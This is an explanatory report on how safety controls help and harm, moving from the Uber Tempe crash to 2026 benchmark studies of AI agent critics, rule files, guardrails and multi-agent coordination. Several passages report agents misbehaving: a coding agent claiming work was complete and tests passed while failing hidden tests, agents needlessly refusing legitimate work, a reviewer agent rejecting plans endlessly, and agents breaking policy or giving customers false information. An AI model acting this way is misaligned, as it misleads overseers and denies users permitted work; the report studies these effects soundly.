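Successful TCAS manoeuvres are easier to trace than deterred hijackings because crews report them, but it is still hard to tell how many prevented a collision. In January 2001, for example, a trainee controller in Japan gave an instruction that conflicted with TCAS, and two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet, according to Albright. The pilots saw each other in time, but they might not have at night, when the Überlingen collision happened.

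### The disabled brakes in Tempe

Uber tested its self-driving software in Volvo cars that came with their own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. To avoid a conflict between the two systems, Uber's engineers had Volvo's shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the American investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber and Volvo considered the two incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not rank commands from two sources.

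Uber was also worried about false alarms that would make the car swerve or brake violently. When its software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. If it could not then avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

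The worry about needless braking was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars in the 18 months before the crash, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though a car can be rear-ended without having braked needlessly.

All this left the human operator as the main protection in an emergency. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

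On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The table shows the last seconds and what Volvo's systems would have done according to a simulation Volvo ran afterwards.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator | Volvo's systems, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down | – |
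| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down | – |
| 2.5 | Predicts a bicycle staying in the next lane | Looking down | Warn the driver |
| 1.4 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down | Brake |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts the one-second pause | Looking down, then up | – |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road | – |
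| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel | – |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator had spent about a third of her driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

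Volvo simulated the crash 20 times, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but the margin is large enough that the disabled braking system would probably have saved her.

After the crash, Uber let Volvo's warning and braking systems operate while its own software was driving. It also changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The two braking systems could evidently work together, so switching one off was not the only way to avoid a conflict.

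These changes address the path that led to Herzberg's death, but Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which could reveal little about rare failures at higher speeds. The investigation also did not establish how many wrong brake commands, if any, Uber had prevented by disabling Volvo's systems.

### What an investigation cannot count

Flight recorders and vehicle data make the sequence of events in these accidents unusually certain, but they don't show what should be changed. Several changes could have prevented each accident, and removing the safety measure was only one of them. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause in Tempe, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. BEA blamed the co-pilot's deliberate act and a medical system that relied on pilots to report their own illnesses, and its recommendations dealt with pilots'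 health and finances instead of the cockpit door. The German investigators criticised both Skyguide and the ambiguous rules on TCAS.

An investigation also starts from a failure, so it cannot show how often the measure fails. One accident is too few to estimate the rate precisely, even when someone has counted the uneventful trips. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If each trip carried the same independent risk, one death would be compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2 million trips. The route attracts attention only because someone died there, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

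The benefits of a safety measure are harder to count than its failures, because nobody investigates a hijacking that a reinforced cockpit door deterred. We can still estimate how large that benefit must be to outweigh the harm. The Germanwings and LAM crashes killed 183 people, and the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. Even if all 183 deaths are attributed to the doors, the doors save lives in expectation if they had more than about a 1 in 16 chance of preventing one attack on the scale of September 2001. Better airport screening and passengers who fight back may have prevented the same attacks, so only part of the benefit can be attributed to the doors, and nobody knows how much.

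None of the three accidents therefore shows that the measure did more harm than good overall. Finding that out requires a comparison group, which many of the road and hospital studies had. Volvo's simulation is a partial substitute. It replayed one crash with the brakes switched back on, but not the thousands of uneventful trips on which two braking systems might have interfered with each other.

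## Benchmark experiments that run the same agent with and without a control

Researchers who study AI agents can replay hundreds of tasks with and without a control, whereas Volvo could replay only one crash. They usually do this on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In the 2026 experiments, some controls enabled agents to complete many tasks they had previously failed and caused few new failures, while one control cut an agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

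### Recoveries and disruptions

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied critics, which are language models that watch an agent work, predict whether it will fail, and step in if failure looks likely. They sorted tasks by how each ended with and without the critic. The table applies this method to their pilot in a simulated household, scaled up to 1,000 tasks.

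| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | 783 | 107 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without the critic | 62 (disruptions) | 48 |

Three rates summarise the table:

- The failure rate p is the share of all tasks that fail without the critic: 890 of 1,000, or 0.89.
- The recovery rate r is the share of those failing tasks that the critic rescues: 107 of 890, or 0.12.
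- The disruption rate d is the share of succeeding tasks that it spoils: 62 of 110, or 0.56.

Recoveries make up p × r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p) × d, so:

Change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In the pilot this comes to 0.107 − 0.062, a gain of about 4.5 points (the measured gain was 4.7). The change is positive when p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to:

p > d / (r + d)

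The threshold here is a failure rate of 0.56 / 0.68, or 82 per cent. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, so the critic helped. It turned more than half of the successes into failures and rescued only one failure in eight, but there were very few successes to lose. With the same r and d, the success rate of an agent that failed half its tasks would fall by 22 percentage points.

But r and d may change, partly because they include luck. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at any task, and its control does nothing. On a second run, 10 per cent of the failed tasks will succeed and 90 per cent of the successful ones will fail. The recovery rate is then 0.10, the disruption rate is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.90, equal to the failure rate. The formula correctly shows no net change, but r and d make the control look powerful. Much of the 0.56 in the household pilot could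 be the same kind of luck. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, therefore recommend running each pair several times.

### A critic that predicted failure well and prevented little of it

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether its run succeeded. On new tasks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it would give a random step from a failing run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run about 94% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

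When the critic put the risk of failure above 60 per cent, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tried both responses with the critic's raw risk scores and with scores adjusted for overconfidence, for four versions in total. They tested three agents on three benchmarks: HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several sources), GAIA (research tasks that need tools) and ALFWorld (the simulated household). The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of the four versions.

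| Agent | HotPotQA, 100 tasks | GAIA, 30 tasks | ALFWorld, 202 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic helped only on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed. The largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat even that as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size, because an experiment this small can reliably detect only changes of about four points or more.

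MiniMax's decline is much clearer. It answered between 61 and 69 per cent of the HotPotQA questions correctly in three runs without the critic, and between 34 and 42 per cent in every run with it. This is good evidence that the critic did great harm, but the paper's explanation in terms of r and d is shakier. An appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA together, which would have left its success rate almost unchanged, so the appendix's r and d for this agent can't be right.

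Vasudev and colleagues traced the harm to the first two steps of a run, when the agent often already had the answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, one agent immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After three interventions it replied in Chinese characters, which the benchmark marked wrong. In another run, the agent knew which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent started a search, the critic objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps before answering. On HotPotQA, the share of questions that MiniMax never answered rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent.

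Delaying the critic until after the fifth step slightly improved Qwen's performance on HotPotQA, but Qwen still did worse than with no critic. On the household tasks, the delay eliminated the gain from using the critic.

### Why a better critic would gain little

A perfect critic would never interrupt a successful run, so d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this gain by allowing interventions only on HotPotQA questions that the agent had failed without the critic. The three agents gained between 4.0 and 7.7 points. The gain is small because r is small, meaning that undoing an action or warning the agent rarely turns a failing run into a successful one. The standard warning was a request to reconsider because the action might lead to failure, with no explanation of what was wrong.

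Enlarging the critic from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters did not make it better at predicting failure. The researchers attributed this to too little variety in the training data. For Qwen on HotPotQA, the critic's interventions did hardly better than random ones. The success rate was 57 per cent with no interventions, 51 per cent with the critic's, and 49 per cent with interventions at random steps, which were about as frequent as the critic's.

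The researchers conclude that accuracy is a secondary factor, which is true of the possible gain but much less true of the harm. For MiniMax, the perfect critic is almost 30 points better than the real one. An AUROC of 0.94 is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a critic raises at a given cut-off. In one run of 100 questions, Qwen was interrupted three times on 78 of them, although it would have answered 58 of the 100 correctly if left alone. It must therefore have been interrupted three times on at least 36 questions that it would have answered correctly.

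### What a 50-task pilot can tell

Vasudev and colleagues recommend piloting a critic on 50 to 100 tasks to estimate p, r and d, and using it only if p is safely above the threshold. Within the pilot, p exceeds the threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, so the test amounts to checking whether the success rate rose. The separate rates are still useful because they show whether a poor result comes from too few recoveries or too many disruptions.

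A 50-task pilot can detect a large loss, but it can't reliably detect a small gain. A fall like MiniMax's would show up as a net loss of about 13 tasks. At the household rates, one pass through the 50 tasks would produce about five recoveries and three disruptions, and a critic with no effect would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The full household experiment did confirm a gain, but the agent's success rate without the critic was 5.8 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent in the pilot. The researchers have checked the method only where the pilot and the full run used the same kind of task.

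### A long procedure or a single sentence

Written instructions can also help agents complete some tasks and cause them to fail others. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested such instructions on CHI-Bench, a simulation of American healthcare administration in which agents handle cases using 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The tasks cover prior authorisation (requests for an insurer's approval before treatment), utilisation management (the insurer's review of those requests) and care management (the coordination of patients' care). They gave agents a procedure of about 5,200 characters that told them how to plan, check their work and stay within their authority.

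They also tried a single sentence telling the agent to reread everything it wrote to the system and confirm that the system had saved it. Weaker models often took an action and moved on without checking that it had worked. Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, completed 2 of 20 tasks with no added instructions, 1 with the long procedure and 4 with the single sentence. Chance could easily produce differences this small. A score that gives credit for partly finished work followed the same pattern, at 0.43 with no added instructions, 0.39 with the procedure and 0.59 with the sentence.

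Johnson and Naimi suggest that long instructions compete with the task for a model's limited capacity. A version of the procedure cut to 1,200 characters scored 0.48, which fits that idea. Limited capacity can't explain everything, though, because the procedure's effects on strong models varied widely. In prior authorisation, it raised the success rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code from 12 to 32 per cent. But it lowered Gemini's partial-credit score by 0.25 in utilisation management and Kimi's by 0.19 in care management. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.6-sol anywhere.

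With Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers added a definition of done for each case, which listed what complete work should contain according to the case's own policy and published standards. The table gives the success rates for single attempts at 25 tasks of each type.

| Type of task | No added instructions | Long procedure | Procedure and definition of done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 24% | 40% | 68% |
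| Utilisation management | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| Care management | 40% | 56% | 40% |

Choosing among five attempts raised the prior authorisation figure to 84 per cent. The definitions did not use the answer key, but the researchers refined them after seeing which of the same 25 tasks failed, so they may work less well on new cases. When the researchers removed the case-specific facts and kept the general advice, success in prior authorisation was 48 per cent. Including the facts turned seven failures into successes and two successes into failures, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The care management row is the least reliable because the runs used different simulated patients.

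The procedure itself may have caused some failures. It told agents to "drive the case to its correct terminal status", and one agent kept submitting requests that it should have held back. Giving the agent explicit permission to override the software's recommendation to submit did not help. When the researchers rewrote the paragraph so that refusing, escalating and asking for more information counted as complete outcomes, the agent's score on the task where this failure was most persistent rose from zero to full marks.

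Rules can also conflict. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules. One rule required safeguards against processing the same request twice, and another required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents put the task first, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the safeguards, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although it failed most of the hidden ones. These reports were misleading but not made up, because the agent's own tests had passed.

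Dhuri found no bugs of the kinds he was looking for, with or without the rules file, so the file could only make no difference or do harm. He ran each combination once, and the 11 steps came from just four projects, so another run might give different results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested such files more widely and found that coding agents mostly followed them but did not generally complete more tasks.

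### Interventions that rescued far more than they spoiled

Liu and colleagues built a control called LivePlan for agents that fix bugs in real software projects. It uses fixed rules to detect signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating the same action or being about to submit a repair it hasn't tested. A second, stronger model suggests the next step only when a rule detects such a sign. The researchers compared LivePlan with advice given every five steps and with SAGE, an existing method that analyzes a finished run and writes a new plan for another attempt. The table shows the number of recoveries and disruptions on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for agents built on three models.

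| Control | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LivePlan | 33 recovered, 2 disrupted | 38 recovered, 2 disrupted | 21 recovered, 7 disrupted |
| Advice every five steps | 35 recovered, 16 disrupted | 42 recovered, 11 disrupted | 22 recovered, 17 disrupted |
| SAGE | 19 recovered, 26 disrupted | 28 recovered, 12 disrupted | 16 recovered, 22 disrupted |

LivePlan rescued about as many tasks as the regular advice but spoiled far fewer. This is good evidence that choosing when to step in matters, at least when the advice is useful. The agents' success rates rose by 5 to 15 points, although the adviser's extra ability probably explains part of the gain. When stock messages replaced the adviser, the rates rose by only about 2 to 6 points.

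In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) got good results from small critics. A larger model, which could see how each recorded run had ended, trained the critic to intervene only where this would probably help. When it intervened, the critic told the agent what was wrong and suggested a correction. On 50 bug-fixing tasks, a critic with 1.7 billion parameters raised the number of successes from 15 to 22, with eight recoveries and one disruption. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters, the same size as Vasudev and colleagues', raised it to 18.

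A split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The size of the gain is much less certain. Reusing stored calculations to save computing changed only a few of the critic's decisions, but the number of successes dropped from 22 to 18.

Neither experiment contradicts the disruption formula. Both controls kept d low by intervening more selectively, and both gave the agent something specific to act on. Some of these results may carry over to real work. *Wink* (Nanda, 2026) reports that in a live trial of a similar system at Meta, agents had fewer failed tool calls and engineers had to step in less often. The trial shows smoother sessions, which may or may not mean better code.

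### What a success rate leaves out

A wrong answer is the worst possible outcome on HotPotQA, so a critic that lowers the success rate there has no offsetting benefit. In other settings, an agent can do damage while completing its task. *OSGuard* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer as a person would. The agent completed every task, but 37.8 per cent of them unsafely. The best available guardrail judged 79.9 per cent of individual actions correctly, but it reduced unsafe completions only modestly and did not change the number of safe ones.

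In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how agents succeeded on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes involved a violation, such as breaking a policy or giving the customer false information. A language model identified the violations, so these figures are approximate. A control that stopped such violations could lower the success rate even while improving the service.

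The same control can appear to help or harm depending on what is measured. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 conditional rules from 461 recorded failures and gave them to Claude Code, a coding agent. Each of the 100 test tasks combined legitimate work with a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them.

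| Outcome, share of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused | 0% | 19.3% |
| Trap handled, work completed, nothing abnormal | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules clearly succeeded on the measures in the first and last rows. Chance could explain the fall in completed work but not the rise in needless refusals. The three reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgements. Every task also contained a trap. Traps are rare in ordinary work, so there would be fewer abnormal actions to prevent and the needless refusals would matter more.

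A success rate doesn't show whether a control moved failures elsewhere, and few of these experiments looked for that directly. *RAIL Guard* (2026) did, using a control that checked agents' tool calls before they ran. The control raised the share of safe runs from 89.4 to 92.9 per cent without a measurable loss of completed tasks. In the 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after a safety warning, it never switched to a different unsafe call. With so few cases, the true rate of switching could still be as high as about one in ten (the 95 per cent upper bound by the 3/n rule).

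*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare lost tasks with prevented violations. The software it tests checks every proposed action against a formal version of the customer-service policy and blocks those the policy forbids. Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in 1,390 conversations without the software, and none with it. When the software refused an action without explanation, task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent, a loss of about 53 tasks. When it also named the broken rule and suggested what to do, success was 70.9 per cent, and the remaining loss of about 25 tasks could be due to chance.

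Even the unexplained refusals are therefore worth having if the average forbidden action does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as a failed task. Changing another customer's order probably does that much damage, but changing the right order without asking the customer to confirm may not. When the refusals include explanations, the break-even point falls to about 0.8 times.

The same researchers also tested the software against attackers who try to trick an agent into harmful actions, this time setting it to let agents read records but change almost nothing. The share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. If attackers targeted one session in 1,000, the software would cause nearly 800 ordinary tasks to fail for each successful attack it prevented, so it would be worth using only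 if a successful attack did at least as much harm as that many failed tasks. Most of the failures it caused in ordinary tasks came from the restriction on changes. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks seldom required changes, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, and agents completed about 75 per cent of ordinary tasks both with and without the software.

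## Measured costs of coordination and runtime checks

Besides spoiling some tasks, a control uses computing power and keeps agents or people waiting. If the control is another agent that directs or reviews the work, coordination takes time too, because the agents have to inform, wait for and check one another. The overhead varies widely. In recent measurements, a set of fixed rules added about 12 milliseconds to a two-second request, while one kind of agent team needed six times as many turns as a single agent.

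### Links grow faster than the team

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n agents has up to n(n − 1)/2 links between pairs, so doubling a team from four agents to eight raises the maximum from 6 links to 28.

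Suppose each pair of agents that communicate spends five minutes of every hour talking. In a team of four where everyone talks to everyone, each agent spends 15 minutes talking and 45 working, so the team gets 180 minutes of work done per hour. The team could instead have one agent only coordinate, with the other three talking only to that agent.

| Agents | Links, all-to-all | Work per hour, all-to-all | Links, hub | Work per hour, hub |
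|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 180 minutes | 3 | 165 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 210 minutes | 6 | 330 minutes |
| 8 | 28 | 200 minutes | 7 | 385 minutes |
| 13 | 78 | 0 minutes | 12 | 660 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 0 minutes | 19 | 660 minutes |

Without a hub, adding an eighth agent lowers the team's output, and 13 agents spend the whole hour communicating. A hub is worthwhile for eight agents but not for four. At 12 workers, reports take up the hub's whole hour, so adding more workers doesn't increase output. If the hub misunderstands something, it can mislead the whole team.

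The formula gives the largest possible number of links. Agents that work on unrelated files may never need to communicate, and in that case a bigger team gets more work done.

### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures these costs in AI agents across 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one way of organising the agents. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response, and the success rates are averages over all the benchmarks.

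| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Turns per task | Overhead in turns | Success rate | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 7.2 | – | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately; software joins up their answers | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| All-to-all | In rounds of debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hub | Through an agent that assigns and checks work | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
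| Hybrid | Through a hub, with some direct links | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. Communication between agents used part of this budget and left less for reasoning. A single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn, but a hybrid team could use only about 110.

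The reported efficiency figures cast some doubt on whether the budgets were equal, though. In those figures, the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as the hub team, although their success rates were nearly the same. That is possible only if the hub team used about three times as many tokens. If so, extra computing may explain some of the teams' gains, and their losses look even worse.

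Results also vary widely around these averages. The next table shows the relative change in success for the best and worst kind of team on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (all-to-all) | −35% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (hub) |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (hub) | +57% (independent) |
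| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (all-to-all) | −11% (independent) |

In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while a second went through company filings and a third looked at operations. The hub then combined their findings, and success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The Minecraft tasks don't divide up this way. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft a wall. A hub team assigned the recipe look-up to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The look-up was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents only produced messages for the others to read.

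### What the hub's checks caught

Hub teams had 285 per cent overhead, but they left out information they needed in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 25 per cent for single agents, depending on the set-up. They also contradicted themselves less often. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the hub, which compared the workers' reasoning before combining their answers.

The error amplification figures, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for hub teams, estimate from the agents' text how much extra work their errors caused, not how often they failed. Failure rates differed much less. The success rates in the table imply that independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and hub teams about as often as a single agent. The independent teams were also an unusually weak baseline, because the software joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.

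Coordination introduced a new kind of failure, in which agents misread messages or did conflicting work. It affected 1.8 per cent of cases in hub teams, 3.2 per cent in all-to-all teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams. A single agent can't fail in this way, so the extra links in hybrid teams caused new failures in place of some that the checks prevented.

### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold comes from an equation they fitted to all 260 results. If each quantity is measured in standard deviations from its average, and the equation's other terms are left aside, then:

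Effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single agent's success

The effect is zero when the single agent's success is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, reported as a success rate of about 45 per cent. Such a threshold is plausible because when an agent already does well, teammates, like critics, have few failures to correct and many successes they could disrupt.

The threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 has a margin of error from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above. The −0.236 loses statistical significance when Kim and colleagues correct for the number of terms they tested, and also when they allow for the results coming from only six benchmarks. They say that their corrections confirm the threshold, but the term that stays significant after both shows only that tasks that are easy for one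 agent tend to be easy for a team.

Chance could explain some of this pattern. On two benchmarks, each configuration ran on only 20 tasks, so a success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. If a single agent scored above its true success rate by chance, any team would look worse by comparison.

Kim and colleagues report that the threshold fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But the benchmark averages include clear exceptions. All-to-all teams did better than a single agent that already completed 62.9 per cent of the office tasks, while hub teams did worse than one that completed only 34.4 per cent of the command-line tasks. How well the work divides up seems to matter at least as much as how well a single agent does.

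The full equation explains about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates when tested on results left out of the fitting. A simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 per cent. The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations left out, but those came from the same six benchmarks as the fitted results. Its predictions of success rates were much less reliable on a new benchmark.

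Neither overhead nor error amplification had a statistically significant direct effect in the equation, but that doesn't show they are harmless. Kim and colleagues used a single overhead figure for each arrangement across all benchmarks. With only five overhead values, the equation could hardly separate the effect of overhead from the effects of everything else that differed between the arrangements.

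### A reviewer that never approves

Political institutions also have to decide who proposes, who reviews and who carries out the work. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised agents along the lines of seven historical governments and compared them with a single agent. Three of these show the costs of review best:

- In the Tang model, named after the Chinese dynasty, one agent drafts a plan and another can send it back for revision. Six "ministries" then carry it out in parallel.
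- The US federal model has five points of review, and a rejection usually ends the task.
- The Edo model, after the Japanese shogunate, divides the work among four agents that run in parallel without a reviewer.

The table gives the average score on 23 office and research tasks, with the number of tokens per task in brackets.

| Model | Single agent | Tang | US federal | Edo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
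| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.1% (9,000) | 88.2% (92,000) | 43.0% (123,000) | 83.7% (48,000) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% (4,000) | 21.6% (89,000) | 13.0% (22,000) | 12.3% (6,000) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% (241,000) | 27.2% (235,000) | 51.1% (410,000) | 87.7% (216,000) |

The Tang reviewer was part of the best team with MiniMax, but with Kimi it rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without an approval. The Kimi team used about 22 times as many tokens as a single agent and scored no better.

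Fei and colleagues' software has an optional setting that would stop the loop by forcing an approval after a set number of rejections, but it would also let through the plans the reviewer kept rejecting. Sending those plans to a person instead would shift the burden to that person.

These results are only suggestive, because Fei and colleagues ran each combination once. The MiniMax teams also had far more computing than the single agent, so the structure alone may not explain their gains. Kimi did worst of the three models on these tasks but best on a harder set of 104, which suggests that something other than ability held it back. On the harder tasks, the Tang team scored within about two points of the single agent with every model. A chain of officials modelled on Qin and Han China, with no power to reject anything, beat the single agent by five to eight points.

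*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) found that review can be worth the overhead if the model is good enough to act on it. Giving coding agents a bug-fixing procedure as written instructions made no difference, but when software enforced each step and sent faulty work back, their success rate rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the model was too weak.

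They also worked out what happens to the failures that review catches. Suppose an agent gets 20 per cent of its repairs wrong, and a checker whose errors are independent of the agent's misses a tenth of those. Then 2 per cent of all repairs are wrong and go unnoticed. The other 18 per cent become retries or visible stalls, which are usually better than hidden bugs but still take time.

### From a catalogue of failures to controlled tests

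Researchers catalogued how agent teams fail before they measured what coordination costs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of teams working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. It identified 14 failure modes in three groups: unclear specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or inadequate checks.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites this catalogue of failed runs for the claims that 79 per cent of the failures came from specification and coordination, and that agent teams fail between 41 and 87 per cent of the time in production. The production figure needs care because, by the paper's own description, the records came from seven software frameworks, not from companies' daily operations. The catalogue also has no comparison group,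 so it can show that two agents misunderstood each other, but not whether a single agent would have finished the job.

Later researchers have still found the catalogue useful. Kim and colleagues adapted it to count errors in each arrangement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) included it in a wider classification, drawn from 27 papers, that also covers errors in tool use, planning and long tasks. Only two of those papers were mainly about coordination between agents, so the evidence on that subject is still limited.

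Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take up Ao and colleagues' objection that a team often sees more documents, makes more tool calls or writes longer notes than the single agent it is compared with, so a team that wins may just have had more information. That objection applies to the historical governments, where the teams took more steps and produced more text.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five arrangements of AI agents on forecasting 100 questions from a prediction market, using the same model, tools and prompt template for each. They let total computing vary and counted it as part of each arrangement's cost. Three of the five differences they predicted were in the expected direction, but no difference between two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With 100 questions, only a large difference would have remained significant.

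### Milliseconds for rules, seconds for models

A check can be ordinary software rather than another agent. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built for the control room of the Greek electricity transmission network. A language model chooses which analysis to run, and ordinary software enforces four fixed rules: only approved tools can run, the process stops after a set number of steps, an operator must approve any action with side effects before it happens, and every number in the answer comes directly from the results.

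An average request took 2,094 milliseconds, including 1,887 for the model and 12 for the rules. With eight users at once, the rules still took only 16 milliseconds, but the typical request slowed from 1.9 to 6.9 seconds, probably because requests had to queue for the model.

The 12 milliseconds leave out some of the safety work, such as writing the audit log. Mylonas and colleagues didn't assign 33 milliseconds of the request to any component, so the rules took at most 45 milliseconds, or about 2 per cent of the request. Prifti and colleagues got a similar figure, near 1 per cent, in a simulation of their own checks. Mylonas and colleagues' figures exclude the wait for an operator's approval, because the timed requests only read data.

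The software layer blocked all 45 requests that should have waited for approval, which the same model had carried out when it ran without the layer. But fixed rules can't detect whether the model has understood the question. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, it chose the wrong data or settings without breaking any rule, such as a solar forecast when the operator had asked about wind.

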